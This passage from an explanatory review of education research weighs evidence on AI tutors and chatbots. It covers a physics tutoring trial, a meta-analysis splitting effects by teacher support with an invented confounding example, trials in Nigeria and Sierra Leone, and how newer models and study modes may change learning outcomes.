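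Giving students points for avoiding the assistant made them use it less, including for guidance. They rated their effort higher but did not learn more. Rewarding students for avoiding AI is therefore different from helping them choose the right kind of help.

### A tutor that beat a class

The best-known result in favour of AI tutors designed for teaching comes from a randomised experiment in a university physics course (Kestin and colleagues, 2025). Students learned more in less time with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class, where students solve and discuss problems instead of listening to a lecture. Lehmann and colleagues note that the tutor had safeguards against students simply asking for solutions.

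This was a much harder test than most because the comparison group had good teaching, and it is strong evidence that a carefully designed tutor can teach well. But no group used an ordinary chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show that the safeguards caused the gain. Students also worked at their own pace with the tutor, which is difficult in any class, and this could explain some of the gain and much of the time they saved.

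Designing an AI tool as a tutor doesn't guarantee that students learn more, either. The German Java students did no better with a purpose-built tutor than with plain ChatGPT, and neither group learned more than students without AI. In two experiments with Chinese physics students, five weeks of AI hints and feedback on homework produced only small gains on the final exam, none statistically significant.

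### Why teacher support may not explain a gap of 1.3

In their meta-analysis *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance*, Gu and Yan split 24 effect sizes by whether a teacher supported students while they used AI. The average effect was 1.426 with support and 0.077 without it. If teacher support caused that difference, it would matter far more than giving students AI.

However, teacher support was not randomly assigned across studies. Researchers who included it may also have run longer courses, recruited more motivated classes or tested students on exactly what the teacher had helped them practise. When only the AI group received support, those students got both ChatGPT and more of the teacher's attention, so we can't separate their effects.

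An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that teacher support makes no difference, but that effects average 1.5 on tests taken with AI and 0.1 on tests taken without it. If nine in ten studies with teacher support allowed AI on the test, and one in ten studies without teacher support did, their average effects would be 1.36 and 0.24. A reviewer would find a gap of 1.12 and attribute it to teacher support.

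Better evidence comes from randomised trials in which teachers were present and students took the test alone. In Nigeria, teachers guided after-school English sessions with Microsoft's Copilot, and the effect size was 0.24. In Sierra Leone, mathematics teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons, and the effect size was 0.26. Both gains are useful, but each is only about a sixth of 1.426. Neither trial had a group that used the AI without a teacher, so they can't show what the teachers added.

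Gu and Yan's result also fits poorly with Bartoš and colleagues' analysis of 67 meta-analyses, which found no subgroup with consistent benefits. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a subgroup can have a high average even if AI did nothing or did harm in many of its studies. But Bartoš and colleagues had far more data and corrected for publication bias, while Gu and Yan's split leaves perhaps a dozen studies on each side. Teachers plausibly help students use AI well, but it is unreasonable to expect an effect of 1.4 from their help.

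### What better models change

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Lehmann and colleagues used GPT-3.5, Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, and Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, as did the Middlebury team. Maier and colleagues used a more recent model, but it was an open-weight one that anybody can run, not the strongest available.

The age of the models tested matters less for answers than for other kinds of help. GPT-3.5 could already solve every exercise in the German experiments, and GPT-4o could write both Trio programs. A better model can't make those answers more complete, so the losses from copying them probably still apply to beginners' exercises. In longer assignments, which older models often got wrong, students can now hand over far more of the work than students in these trials could.

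Explanations and feedback from AI tutors should have improved, because newer models are less likely to misread a student's mistake and mislead her. Disappointing results from 2023 or 2024 are therefore weak evidence about AI tutors now, and good results such as Kestin and colleagues' may understate what is possible.

Newer tools also take less effort to use. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, some people spent several minutes writing a single question, rereading the instructions as they went. The researchers suspect that this helped them learn, and expect coding agents, which can complete a task without such questions, to reduce learning more.

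AI companies have responded to the worry about chatbots giving answers by adding learning modes that favour guiding questions, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode. The Sierra Leone trial compared Guided Learning with ordinary lessons, not with ordinary Gemini, so we can't tell from it what the mode itself contributed. Maier and colleagues also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and that people get round such limits when an unrestricted chatbot is available. A student doing homework can open an ordinary chat in another tab, which the pupils in the Turkish classrooms couldn't easily do.
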